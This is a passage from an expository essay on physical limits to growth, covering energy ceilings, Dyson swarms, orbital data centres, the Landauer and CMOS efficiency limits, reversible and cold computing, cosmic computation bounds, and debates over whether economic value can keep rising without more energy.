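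Once data centres use most of the electricity supply, they can't keep growing by taking electricity from other users. Von Hoerner's forecast failed because he projected a temporary growth rate too far ahead, and this forecast could fail in the same way. Energy use could grow by 15% a year if automated factories built power plants fast enough, but recent data-centre growth is hardly evidence that they will. Nachtrieb and Smith themselves list several things that could slow AI's growth, including rising energy prices, more efficient computing and a shortage of training data.

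Smith works at Blue Origin, a rocket company that plans to put data centres in orbit, and the paper calls collecting solar power in space "the obvious next step". This commercial interest is mainly a reason to be wary of the 15%, since the arithmetic is easy to check.

### A swarm of collectors around the Sun

Almost all of the Sun's light misses Earth. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that an advanced civilisation might surround its star to collect the energy it gives off. A rigid shell of that size would be unstable and no known material could withstand the stresses, so most designs use a Dyson swarm, which is a large number of separate collectors orbiting the star.

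*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) places the swarm roughly as far from the Sun as Mercury, where each square metre receives about 9,000 watts, nearly seven times as much as at Earth. Large, lightweight mirrors would focus the sunlight onto heat engines or solar cells, and the power could then be beamed elsewhere.

A complete sphere at that distance would have an area of 4.2 × 10²² square metres. Half of Mercury's mass would be enough to cover it with mirrors weighing 3.9 kilograms per square metre, as much as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. The mirrors could be far lighter, since they need only a reflective film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick and struts to support it. Collectors as light as Binder's plastic solar panel, which weighs 100 grams per square metre, would need only 1.3% of Mercury's mass.

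### Dismantling Mercury

Armstrong and Sandberg propose taking Mercury apart with energy from the growing swarm. They assume that:

- the project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury;
- a third of the sunlight that the collectors receive reaches Mercury as usable power;
- a tenth of that power launches material into space;
- turning the material into collectors and putting them in orbit takes five years;
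- half of the planet is suitable for collectors.

A square kilometre of collectors receives 9 billion watts and delivers 3 billion, and 300 million of those are used to launch material. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 million joules, so 300 million watts can launch 33 kilograms a second, or more than 5 billion kilograms in five years. Half of that makes about 670 square kilometres of new collectors. If each five-year batch were 670 times the size of the last, the sixth would complete the sphere. In Armstrong and Sandberg's model, completing the sphere takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of Mercury disappears in the last four years.

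Starting with more panels would save little time, but the project would take about 250 years if the processing period were 50 years instead of five. The plan also requires factories that can mine, refine and build in space without human help.

Armstrong and Sandberg mention that Mercury's core might be hard to cool, but their energy budget implies a more serious heat problem. Lifting all of Mercury's matter out of its gravity takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, and the plan uses nine times as much on processing and losses, nearly all of which becomes heat. Mercury's surface would have to be almost 8,000 K, hotter than the Sun's, to radiate that heat in 31 years. At 1,000 K, it would take about 120,000 years.

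Builders could process the material in orbit instead, with radiators much larger than the planet. The launchers would have to stay on Mercury, though, and to keep the planet below 1,000 K they could waste only about 0.2% of the energy they used. Collectors as light as Binder's panel would raise that limit to around 5%, because much less material would have to leave the planet. Building a swarm within decades might still be physically possible, but probably not by taking all of Mercury apart.

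### Keeping the swarm in orbit

To catch all the Sun's light, collectors must follow orbits tilted at many different angles, so their paths come close to one another. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, estimates how long a swarm would last if nobody steered it. The time before a typical collector hits another is roughly its orbital period divided by the fraction of the star's light that the swarm intercepts. For a full swarm on random orbits at Earth's distance, a more exact calculation gives about two months. Each crash would throw out hundreds of fragments fast enough to destroy other collectors, and the whole swarm could be rubble within days.

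Neatly arranged orbits would help prevent collisions at first, but the gravity of planets and the pressure of sunlight would slowly shift the orbits until they crossed. A much sparser swarm would last longer. *Dust to Dust* (2026), a paper on the remains of alien technology, estimates that a swarm of widely spaced objects built to dim a Sun-like star as they passed in front of it would last about a million years.

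These estimates apply to abandoned swarms. Collectors with working engines could avoid one another, and Armstrong and Sandberg point out that they would have plenty of energy for course corrections. A swarm would therefore need careful maintenance, because a long guidance failure would be very dangerous. A swarm that caught 1% of the Sun's light would be safer, with about 16 years before a typical collision at Earth's distance. It would still supply 190 billion times present energy use. At 2% annual growth, energy use would reach that level only 233 years before it reached the Sun's full output.

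### What a swarm would do to Earth

A complete swarm inside Earth's orbit would leave the planet in the dark unless it let some sunlight through. Collectors could turn edge-on as they passed between Earth and the Sun. Only about one part in 74,000 of the swarm would be there at any moment, so the swarm would lose very little power.

The swarm's waste heat would be harder to deal with. The swarm would have to radiate as much power as it absorbed, and if it did so evenly in all directions, Earth would receive as much energy in infrared as it now receives in sunlight. Added to the normal sunlight, this would warm the planet by more than 50 K. Even a swarm that collected 1% of the Sun's output would add about 3.4 watts per square metre, more than human greenhouse gases do today. Engineers could reduce the warming by pointing the radiators away from the plane of Earth's orbit or by shading the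 planet.

### More power than the Sun gives off

A civilisation might eventually use more power than its star emits. The Sun turns about 4 million tonnes of matter into energy every second, but over its ten-billion-year lifetime it will use up less than 0.1% of its mass this way. People could in principle remove gas from the Sun and fuse it in reactors, or let matter fall towards a black hole, which heats the matter intensely and releases far more energy per kilogram than fusion.

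Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis (2025), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, distinguish two limits on a civilisation's energy use. The luminosity limit is the total light output of the stars within the region it can reach, which caps the power available at any moment. The mass limit is the energy it would get by converting all the matter in that region, given by E = mc². This is a finite stock, so it runs out sooner the faster people use it.

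If energy use kept growing by 2% a year after matching the Sun's output, fusing all the Sun's hydrogen would meet demand for about another 1,100 years. Converting the Sun's entire mass into energy with perfect efficiency would extend that to about 1,300 years.

Waste heat would probably end the growth sooner, as on Earth. Room-temperature radiators covering a sphere as wide as the Kuiper belt, the ring of icy bodies beyond Neptune, could shed about 800 times the Sun's output. Growth of 2% a year would reach that level in about 340 years. Hotter or more distant radiators would raise the limit, but by then cooling alone would require an enormous amount of material.

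Haqq-Misra and colleagues also compare these ceilings with ten scenarios for human civilisation 1,000 years from now. In nine of them, energy use ranges from a twentieth of today's level to about 33 times as much, even though several of these societies operate as far out as the Kuiper belt or beyond. In the tenth, AI spreads through the solar system and energy use reaches about 17,000 times today's level, which is still less than a billionth of the Sun's output.

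The scenarios show that a society could spread across the solar system while using far less than all the energy available there. They are weak evidence about what will happen, because researchers built them as consistent stories and did not assign them probabilities. Haqq-Misra and colleagues also suspect they are biased, since all ten include ordinary humans and a surviving biosphere on Earth. A future without either might use far more energy.

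### Data centres in orbit

Putting data centres in orbit may be the first practical step towards using more of the Sun's energy. In early 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. Nachtrieb and Smith note that the application cited progress towards a Type II civilisation as a motive. If each satellite supplied 100 kilowatts to its computers, a million satellites would use 100 gigawatts, about 0.5% of present world energy use.

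Solar panels in a suitable orbit get stronger and steadier sunlight than panels on the ground, so the main question is the cost of launching them. In *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, a Forethought analysis from May, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026) put that cost at about $1,500 per kilogram. They estimate that solar power in orbit would match the cost of off-grid power on Earth if launch cost around $250 per kilogram, and would be cheaper than every present source on Earth at around $50. They are more cautious than Elon Musk, who has said that space will be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years.

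Reaching those prices depends almost entirely on SpaceX making its Starship rocket as reusable as its smaller Falcon rockets. If that goes well, Parrack and Moorhouse expect orbital data centres to compete on cost within three to five years, but not to supply a significant share of computing before 2030. Operators would also need perhaps 38% more panels, racks and cooling equipment over five years, because they could not replace failed chips. Slow links between satellites would probably limit orbital data centres to running AI models rather than training them, at least at first.

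Parrack and Moorhouse find that cooling data centers in orbit is manageable and possibly cheaper than on Earth, although many critics have assumed it would be impossible without air or water. Under the Stefan-Boltzmann law, a slightly hotter radiator loses much more heat, so raising its temperature from 300 K to 350 K cuts the area needed by almost half. However, the chips must stay cool enough to work. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) includes this among the limits that better maintenance cannot remove, along with battery storage for time in Earth's shadow and the risk of debris hitting such large structures.

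In *Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev (2026), who works at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculates that one megawatt of computing in orbit would need 5,640 square metres of solar panels and 2,500 square metres of radiators. The whole spacecraft would weigh 34 to 59 tonnes. At about 40 tonnes per megawatt, it could match the infrastructure cost of a data centre on Earth only if building and launching it cost $250 to $1,000 per kilogram in total. The public price of a dedicated Falcon 9 launch is 3.4 to 13.5 times that, not including the cost of the satellite.

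This is a harder test than the one in the Forethought analysis, whose $250 covers only launch. Turyshev's Falcon 9 figure is also more than twice the $1,500 per kilogram that the Forethought analysis starts from. But both imply that data centres in orbit cannot compete for general computing until launches become several times cheaper.

Launching enough satellites would also be difficult. Turyshev calculates that operators would need 170,000 to 461,000 satellites of 100 kilowatts each to supply the projected growth of American data centres between 2023 and 2028. According to *The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers* (Tomaswick, 2026), a Falcon 9 could carry at most four, so operators would need at least 42,500 launches, or more than 160 a week for five years. (Tomaswick's total of almost 9,000 launches is too low.) Communication is another bottleneck. Laser links can reach 200 gigabits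 a second in good conditions, but clouds and gaps in coverage reduce the average to between 13 and 26.

Turyshev thinks the early prospects are better for computers that process data already in space, such as satellite images, because they would need to send much less data to Earth.

Putting data centres in low orbits would also only partly avoid Earth's heat limit. From 600 kilometres up, Earth fills about 30% of the sky, so a radiator that shone equally in all directions would send about 30% of its heat to Earth. At 2% growth, this reduction in heating would postpone the limit by about 60 years. Operators could postpone it further by turning the radiators edge-on to Earth or moving the data centres to higher orbits.

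## How much more computation each joule could buy

Computing could keep growing after power reaches its ceiling, because better chips can run more calculations with the same power. Forethought's estimate that chips could improve by six orders of magnitude depends on the minimum energy needed to erase information, which the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out in 1961.

### The cost of erasing a bit

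Erasing a bit means resetting it to 0, whether it was a 0 or a 1. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) explains why this must produce heat. At the level of single particles, two different starting states never lead to the same final state. An erased bit ends up as 0 either way, so the difference between its two possible starting values must survive somewhere else. If it survives in another bit, the computer has only moved the information. If it ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, nobody can recover it, and the entropy of the surroundings has risen.

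Entropy is k ln W, where W is the number of microscopic states a system could be in and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. One lost bit doubles W, which adds k ln 2. Adding that much entropy to surroundings at temperature T takes heat equal to T times the increase, so

minimum heat per erased bit = kT ln 2

At a room temperature of 300 K, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) cites an experiment published in *Nature* in 2012 that confirmed the principle.

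In the 1950s John von Neumann guessed that every logical operation must give off this much heat. Landauer showed that only operations that lose information must do so. NOT turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0, so the input can be worked out from the output and no heat is necessary. AND takes two bits and returns 1 only if both are 1. An output of 0 could have come from three different inputs, so an AND gate that keeps only its output has to produce heat.

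Forethought converts erasures into useful arithmetic by considering an operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one. This erases 8 bits, and intermediate steps erase a few more. At ten erasures per operation, the limit is about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Chips in early 2025 performed about 10¹³, a factor of 3 million below the limit. At the long-run rate of improvement given below, the best chips at the end of 2026 would perform about 1.6 × 10¹³, still a factor of almost 2 million below it.

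Ten erasures per operation is low for ordinary circuits, which erase information at almost every gate. Even a very lean 8-bit multiplier would switch about 120 transistors per operation. If every switch erased a bit, the limit would drop to about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule. At 2% growth, that would remove about 125 years of growth, a small part of Forethought's total for software, chips and energy.

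### Why conventional chips stop sooner

Almost all processors use a technology called CMOS, in which transistors switch small electric charges on and off. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, a paper from Epoch AI, estimate how far this technology can go. Their model adds the energy that the transistors use to the energy that the wires between them use:

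energy per operation = (Q × N) + (C × L × N × V²)

Here N is the number of transistors that switch, each of which also charges a wire. Q is the heat from one transistor switching, L is the average length of a wire, V is the voltage, and C is the capacitance per metre of wire, meaning the charge needed to raise the voltage of one metre of wire by one volt.

The model uses ranges because nobody knows the best achievable values. With the middle of each range, an operation on 4-bit numbers switches 300 transistors at a cost of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, and charging the wires costs about the same again. Each part is hard to shrink much further:

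- **Transistors** need 10 to 100 times the Landauer energy per switch, because at lower energies random heat would keep flipping bits.
- **Voltage** is now about 0.7 volts. Cutting it to 0.1 would make charging the wires 49 times cheaper. The theoretical minimum is 0.036 volts, but at that voltage a transistor that is on carries only about four times as much current as one that is off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably cancel the savings.
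- **Wires** have had almost the same capacitance per metre since at least 2007. Making them shorter means packing transistors closer together, and an industry roadmap expects the spacing to shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037.

Ho and colleagues ran the model with many combinations of values and got a central estimate for the limit of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule at 4-bit precision. The energy for a multiplication rises roughly with the square of the number of bits, so the limit at 16-bit precision is 2.9 × 10¹⁴. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip when the paper appeared, did 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule at 16 bits. That leaves room for a 200-fold improvement, within a range of 50 to 1,000 given by Ho and colleagues.

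The efficiency of computers doubled every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000. Since then it has grown by about 29% a year, doubling every 2.7 years. Graphics chips kept to that pace over the 15 years before the paper. If the trend continues, chips will reach the limits on these dates.

| Limit | Improvement needed | Date at 29% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional chips, low estimate | 50× the H100 | 2038 |
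| Conventional chips, central estimate | 200× the H100 | 2044 |
| Conventional chips, high estimate | 1,000× the H100 | 2050 |
| Landauer limit, 120 erasures per operation | 300,000× early 2025 chips | 2074 |
| Landauer limit, 10 erasures per operation | 3 million× early 2025 chips | 2083 |

The last two dates assume that a new technology takes over in the 2040s and that progress doesn't slow, which is optimistic because it has already slowed once. Computers now do about 10¹⁵ times as many calculations per joule as ENIAC did in 1946. The gain that remains before the Landauer limit is large by everyday standards, but it spans less than half as many orders of magnitude as the gain since ENIAC.

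Energy was a small part of the cost of computing when Ho and colleagues wrote. An H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023, and running it nonstop for five years would have used about $3,000 worth of electricity. As chips get cheaper to make, energy will make up a larger share of the cost. But even conventional chips could become much more efficient. At the central estimate of their efficiency limit, a year of the world's energy would power about 10³⁵ operations at 16-bit precision, roughly 10 billion times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

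### Computing without erasing

A computer has to use energy only when it loses information, so one that never loses any could in principle go below the Landauer limit. It could be built from Toffoli gates, which have three inputs and three outputs. The first two bits pass through a gate unchanged, and the third flips only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. No information is lost, because the first two bits are still there and running the gate again turns the third back to 0.

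A long calculation made of such gates fills the memory with intermediate results, and erasing them would use the energy the gates had saved. In 1973 Charles Bennett of IBM found a way to clear them. The computer copies the answer and then runs the whole calculation in reverse, which returns every bit except those in the copy to its starting value. This doubles the running time, because the reverse run takes as long as the forward one. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), Bennett showed in 1989 that a little extra memory could greatly shorten the reverse run.

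Reversible logic could also help long before chips get near the Landauer limit. In an ordinary chip, a wire that represents a 1 holds a charge, and switching it to 0 dumps the charge and turns its energy into heat. An adiabatic circuit changes the voltage gradually, so most of the energy flows back to the power supply. But the circuit can return the charge this way only if it undoes the calculation that put the charge there. *RENESIS* (2026), a paper on software for designing such circuits, points out that a circuit which loses the information needed to do this wastes the full switching energy, which is far more than kT ln 2.

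The main drawback is that the chips must run more slowly. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the London company Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples that running an adiabatic chip at half speed cuts its power use to a quarter. Two such chips then do the work of one fast chip using half the power. In general, doing the same work with n times less power takes n times as many chips, so a millionfold saving would need a million times the hardware.

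Making all that hardware takes energy too. Suppose that manufacturing a chip takes 1% as much energy as running it at full speed for its whole life. If the chip runs n times slower, the running energy per operation falls to 1/n of its original value, but the manufacturing energy per operation rises to n% of that value. The total is lowest at n = 10, where running and manufacturing each take 10% of the original running energy, for a fivefold saving. To save a thousandfold, manufacturing would have to take less than a four-millionth of the energy used to run the chip at full speed for its whole life. Chips that lasted for centuries would make such savings easier, since each would do more work before it needed replacing.

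Errors set another limit. Heat and stray particles sometimes flip a bit, and correcting it means erasing the wrong value, which takes at least kT ln 2 of energy. A computer that made one error per billion operations would need at least a billionth of that energy per operation. If errors occur at a steady rate per second, running more slowly leads to more errors per operation. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, conclude that there is an optimal speed, at which friction and errors together use the least energy.

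Reversible circuits also need extra wires to carry the information that ordinary circuits throw away, and extra steps to clear it. The overhead depends on the calculation. *RENESIS* suggests that the approach best suits repetitive work that keeps the hardware busy.

### What engineers had built by 2026

*Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026) reports that about a dozen research programmes have made adiabatic test chips. Many worked as expected, but none led to a chip complex enough to sell.

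DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, blames the power supply. A reversible chip draws about as much power as an ordinary one but returns most of it, so the supply must store that energy and send it back every clock cycle, up to a billion times a second. The inductors that do this lose some of the energy. If they lose 10% per cycle, the chip can't save more than 90%, however efficient its logic is.

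DeBenedictis proposes superconducting inductors, which store more energy in a given area. One layer of them would be enough for the small, very cold chips that control quantum computers. A high-end AI chip would need hundreds of layers, which nobody has made.

The most advanced prototype is Vaire's Ice River, which combines reversible logic with an energy-recycling power supply on the same chip. In a test in August 2025, it used about 30% less energy than an ordinary chip doing the same calculation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. DeBenedictis told the magazine that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before. But the energy ordinary chips use per calculation falls by about 30% roughly every 17 months. Ice River's logic was also very basic. Earley told eeNews Europe, in *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle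 50% of energy*, that it consisted of shift registers and adders because the team had spent most of its effort on the power supply.

In April 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's chips as proof of concept. The physics of reversible computing is sound, but the demonstration so far is modest, and a 30% energy saving is little evidence of whether a millionfold saving is practical.

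### Cold computers

The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so the minimum energy needed to erase a bit at 30 K is a tenth of that at 300 K. Refrigerating a computer on Earth can't reduce the total energy needed at this limit, because the refrigerator has to pump heat out into warm surroundings, and even a perfect one would use exactly as much energy as the colder erasures saved. Cooling can still help present chips, which use far more energy than the limit, because cold transistors work at lower voltages.

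In space a computer can radiate its heat straight into a sky at about 3 K, but a cold radiator sheds very little heat. Cooling from 300 K to 30 K cuts the energy needed for each erasure by a factor of 10, but by the Stefan-Boltzmann law it also cuts the heat that a square metre of radiator can shed by a factor of 10,000. Each square metre then supports a thousandth as many erasures per second.

Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, works out what this means for a computer that surrounds a star and uses all its light. At best,

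erasures per second = (4 ÷ 3) × P ÷ (kT ln 2) × (1 − T ÷ Tₛ)

P is the star's power output, T is the temperature of the radiators and Tₛ is the temperature of the star's surface, about 5,800 K for the Sun. The last bracket is the share of the light's energy that a perfect engine could convert to work. It includes a factor of 4/3 because radiation carries away a third more entropy per joule than ordinary heat flow. For the Sun, the formula gives these results:

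| Radiator temperature | Distance from the Sun (Earth = 1) | Erasures per second | Erasures per square metre (300 K = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 0.16 | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 32 |
| 300 K | 1.7 | 1.7 × 10⁴⁷ | 1 |
| 100 K | 15 | 5 × 10⁴⁷ | 0.04 |
| 30 K | 170 | 1.8 × 10⁴⁸ | 0.001 |

Running a sphere at 30 K instead of 300 K multiplies its computation by about ten, equal to 116 years of growth at 2%, but takes 10,000 times as much material. If the sphere weighed 100 grams per square metre, like Binder's plastic solar panels, it would need a quarter of Mercury's mass at 300 K and about 140 times Earth's mass at 30 K. Wright finds that doubling the mass of a large sphere increases its computation by only about 20%. Builders short of material would do better with a small, hot sphere, as long as their computers could work at that temperature.

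Writers on the far future have often imagined a "Matrioshka brain", a set of nested spheres in which each layer runs on the waste heat of the one inside it. Wright shows that the extra layers add no computation if the computers run at the Landauer limit. Leaving out the constants, an inner sphere at temperature T₁ does (1/T₁ − 1/Tₛ) units of computation and an outer one at T₂ does (1/T₂ − 1/T₁). The T₁ terms cancel when these are added, so the total is (1/T₂ − 1/Tₛ), the same as the outer sphere could do alone.

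Nesting spheres could help if computers use much more energy per operation than the limit requires, and if that amount doesn't depend on temperature. Five spheres at temperatures from 1,000 K down to 10 K could then use the same starlight about 3.6 times over. That is a small gain for an enormous amount of building, and better chips would make nesting unnecessary.

### Waiting for a colder universe

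The universe cools as it expands. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) argue in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that a civilisation wanting to compute as much as possible should save its energy until the universe is colder. In 1.4 trillion years, the background temperature will have fallen from 3 K to a floor of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ K, and each joule will allow 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it does now. By this reckoning, the mass of Earth, turned into energy at that point, would support more computation than the whole observable universe could today. They suggest that alien civilisations may be invisible because they are waiting, and call this aestivation, after the dormancy of some animals in hot summers.

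A civilisation that cold would have to use energy very slowly, because its waste heat would otherwise keep it warmer than the sky, even if it filled a supercluster of galaxies. Using energy 10,000 times more slowly lets it run ten times colder and perform ten times as many erasures in total. Sandberg and colleagues give three cases for a civilisation that converts all the ordinary matter of a supercluster into energy.

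| Working temperature | Total erasures | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10⁻⁶ K | 10⁹⁰ | 10³³ years |
| 10⁻⁸ K | 10⁹³ | 6 × 10⁴⁴ years |
| 10⁻³⁰ K | 10¹¹⁵ | about 10¹⁷ years for each erasure |

The paper gives 10⁸⁰ for the first case, but its figures for power, time and temperature give 10⁹⁰. Sandberg and colleagues call the second case more realistic, since below 10⁻⁸ K quantum effects cause errors that further cooling can't prevent. The second case would still take so long that protons, if they decay at all, may do so long before it ends.

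The reply came from Bennett, the pioneer of reversible computing, together with the physicist Jess Riedel and Robin Hanson, whose arithmetic about atoms opened the case for slower growth. They argue that a civilisation doesn't have to dump its entropy into the sky. It can put it into anything that has not yet reached equilibrium, such as a hot body and a cold body side by side. An engine running between them can power the erasures, while the unwanted entropy goes into the cold one. The process can continue until the two temperatures are equal, and the number of bits it can erase is

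(maximum entropy − present entropy) ÷ (k ln 2)

This formula does not include the temperature of the sky. Erasing memory consumes negentropy, the gap between maximum and present entropy, and one bit of negentropy erases one bit of memory at any date. The universe has plenty of negentropy because stars are hot and space is cold.

Waiting becomes useful only after a civilisation has used up all the negentropy in the matter it can reach. Even then, Bennett and colleagues note, it could trap some of the background radiation in a large container and use the temperature difference between the container and its other matter. They conclude that a cooling universe gives a civilisation reason to take control of more matter early, but not to go dormant.

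Their objection is convincing about the incentive to wait, but it doesn't rule out a large gain at the very end. They agree that, in their simple model, waiting would help after everything else had run down. A gain of thirty orders of magnitude would support about 3,500 years of economic growth at 2%, but it would become available more than a trillion years from now, to a civilisation that could use it only extremely slowly.

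### The outermost limits

Landauer's principle limits the number of erasures per joule spent. Lloyd calculated something different, the greatest speed of a computer that contains a given amount of energy. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs a time of at least πħ ÷ 2E to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A computer can therefore perform at most

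2E ÷ πħ operations per second

One kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules by E = mc², enough for 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. To reach that speed, the machine would have to turn all its matter into energy, and its memory would be a plasma at more than half a billion degrees. Lloyd calculated that clearing the errors from a one-litre version would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts flowing through the box, slightly more than the Sun's output, even with only one error in every 10 billion operations.

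A later paper, *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, lowers the limit to about 10⁴⁷ operations per second if the machine does many at once, and 10⁴² if it does them one after another. Lloyd estimates about 10⁴⁰ for a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus.

A computer that erases information as it runs could not reach even that figure. At room temperature and ten erasures per operation, 10⁴⁰ operations a second would release 3 × 10²⁰ watts from a single kilogram, about 1,700 times the sunlight that falls on Earth. Vinding's figure of 250 more years of doubling is generous because it uses Lloyd's highest limit. Unless almost every step is reversible, heat will stop the doubling long before it reaches the quantum limit.

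Krauss and Starkman (2004), in *Universal Limits on Computation*, look for a limit that applies to a computer of any size. They imagine a civilisation that sends out self-copying machines at nearly the speed of light to turn matter into radiation and beam it home. Because the expansion of the universe is speeding up, energy from machines that go too far can never reach home, and the radiation that does return loses energy on the way. In their simplest model, only an eighth of the volume within the cosmic horizon is close enough for energy to return, and expansion takes seven-eighths of that energy, so the civilisation collects 1/64 of the total, or 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules. Correcting the model for the matter in today's universe would roughly double that.

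Dividing the uncorrected figure by kT ln 2 at the lowest temperature the universe will reach gives 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits. By coincidence, this is close to Lloyd's estimate in *Computational capacity of the universe* that all the matter in the universe can have performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang. If the machines stayed where they are and sent back only their results, the total would be about a sixth as large. The limit applies only to bits whose processing takes energy, so a reversible computer could take more steps, but its errors would still use up the energy supply.

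Krauss and Starkman's 600-year limit on Moore's law comes from the total of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits. Reaching that total from a single bit takes about 399 doublings, or 599 years at 18 months each. The largest AI training runs of mid-2026 already used about 10²⁷ operations, which leaves 93 orders of magnitude. Doubling every 18 months would use these up in about 460 years, and growing 2% a year would take about 10,800 years.

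## Whether economic value can rise without more energy

Once energy capture has reached its ceiling and machines are as efficient as physics allows, people can do only a fixed amount of useful work each year. Economic output can then keep rising only if they find more valuable ways to use that work. The limits on computation don't rule this out, because they restrict how many operations a computer can run, and the results of those operations could still become more valuable.

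### Murphy's argument from energy's share of spending

Murphy thinks that output would soon stop rising as well. His blog post *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist* makes the case through a dinner conversation with an economics professor, and *Limits to economic growth* makes it more formally. The steps are:

1. Energy use stops growing and efficiency gains run out. In an earlier post, *Can Economic Growth Last?*, Murphy expects overall efficiency to no more than about double.
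2. Any further growth has to come from things that need hardly any extra energy, such as counselling or fine art.
3. Energy, food and materials therefore take a shrinking share of spending. If they make up half the economy at first and the economy grows tenfold each century, their share is 5% after 100 years and 0.5% after 200.
4. A vital good in limited supply can't become almost free, because one person could then buy all of it and raise the price.
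5. The share must therefore stop falling at some floor.
6. Growth then ends, because any further rise in spending only pushes up the price of energy.

The lower the floor, the more the economy can still grow. If physical goods start at 50% of the economy and can't fall below 25%, the economy can only double, which takes 35 years at 2% growth. In the dinner conversation, energy starts at 10% of GDP and the economist accepts a floor of 1%. That allows a tenfold rise, or 116 years of growth at the same rate.

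*Can Economic Growth Last?* also argues that if food fell to 1% of the economy but still took as many farmers to produce, farmers would be too poor to buy what everyone else could. But farming already makes up only about 1% of the American economy, and farmers are not destitute, because machines allow very few people to do the work. If robots did all of it, wages would set no lower limit on food's share of the economy.

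### Where the argument is weakest

A vital good can be cheap if it is plentiful. Everyone needs air, but it is free because there is more than enough for everybody. Energy could also be very cheap if people had as much as they wanted. A monopolist would find it difficult to buy up the whole supply, since each purchase would raise the price of the rest. But energy could be expensive even without a monopolist if demand from people and computers far exceeded the available power, so a floor on its price is plausible.

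The last step is much weaker, because output can grow even if energy's share of spending stays fixed. Suppose a household spends $1 on energy and $99 on 99 music lessons. Teachers then find a way to teach twice as much in an hour, so the household gets the equivalent of 198 old lessons without using more energy. If energy stays at 1% of spending and the equivalent of an old lesson still costs $1, the energy bill rises to $2 and total spending to $200. The household is learning twice as much music, but in Murphy's argument the extra $100 counts as inflation.

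In the epilogue to *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, Murphy concedes that life could keep improving on a fixed energy supply, perhaps for thousands of years. He doubts that it would improve by 2% a year, and prefers to call the improvement "development". Economists would call it growth if people were willing to pay for it, so the dispute is partly about terminology.

How much an energy ceiling would limit economic growth depends on how easily other things can replace energy. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. The results below assume that energy starts at 5% of spending and that its supply stays fixed while everything else becomes a million times more productive.

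| Elasticity of substitution | Rise in output | Energy's final share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a fixed mixture) | none | 100% |
| 0.5 | 20× | almost 100% |
| 1 | 500,000× | 5% |
| 2 | 900,000× | 0.005% |

Growth stops in the first two rows, but energy then takes nearly all spending. If energy limited growth, its share of spending would climb steeply. It could not settle at 1% while everything else kept improving and output stood still.

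### What economists reply

Most growth models do not depend on growth lasting forever. Their "long run" is usually a few decades, long enough for booms and recessions to average out. An economics student made a similar point in the comments under *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, and expected growth to eventually approach zero. Murphy replied that many other commenters had defended unlimited growth.

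Abbot and Malani (2025) reply in more detail in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*. They accuse Murphy of a "category error", because GDP is the value of goods and not a physical quantity. They imagine a country with a fixed amount of land that produces only housing and entertainment. Its output can rise if builders add storeys, if television brings one play to a larger audience, or if people move land from housing to entertainment that they value more. Similarly, a new pill that prevents dementia could be worth an enormous amount but take hardly any more energy to make than an old pill.

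Abbot and Malani also estimate when the economy would reach the waste-heat limit. Their model assumes that the economy keeps growing at its historical rate, and calculates how much energy this would take. Their estimates range from less than 100 years to never, depending on how quickly ideas get harder to find. The range is wide because they estimate that energy has a weight of only about 2% in production, so if productivity growth falls short by 0.1 percentage points, energy use has to grow 5 percentage points faster to make up for it. In reality, people would probably accept slightly slower growth instead.

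The same 2% weight implies that an energy ceiling would barely slow economic growth. Energy use grew by 2.07% a year between 1965 and 2020, so stopping that growth would lower annual economic growth by only about 0.04 percentage points. In Murphy's accounting, however, energy contributes roughly 2 of the economy's 3 percentage points of annual growth. Both estimates rest on assumptions that are not safe for centuries ahead. Murphy's figure assumes that output per joule would improve no faster if energy use stopped growing, while the 2% weight assumes that other inputs could keep replacing energy as easily as they do now, however scarce it became.

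### What past decoupling shows

Output has grown faster than energy use for decades. The IEA's *State of Energy Policy 2026* reports that the world uses about 30% less energy per unit of output than in 2000, so each joule now supports over 40% more output. According to ESMAP's *Energy Efficiency*, a chapter in a report on the United Nations' energy goals, the world economy grew by 3.1% a year between 2010 and 2023 while energy demand grew by 1.4%.

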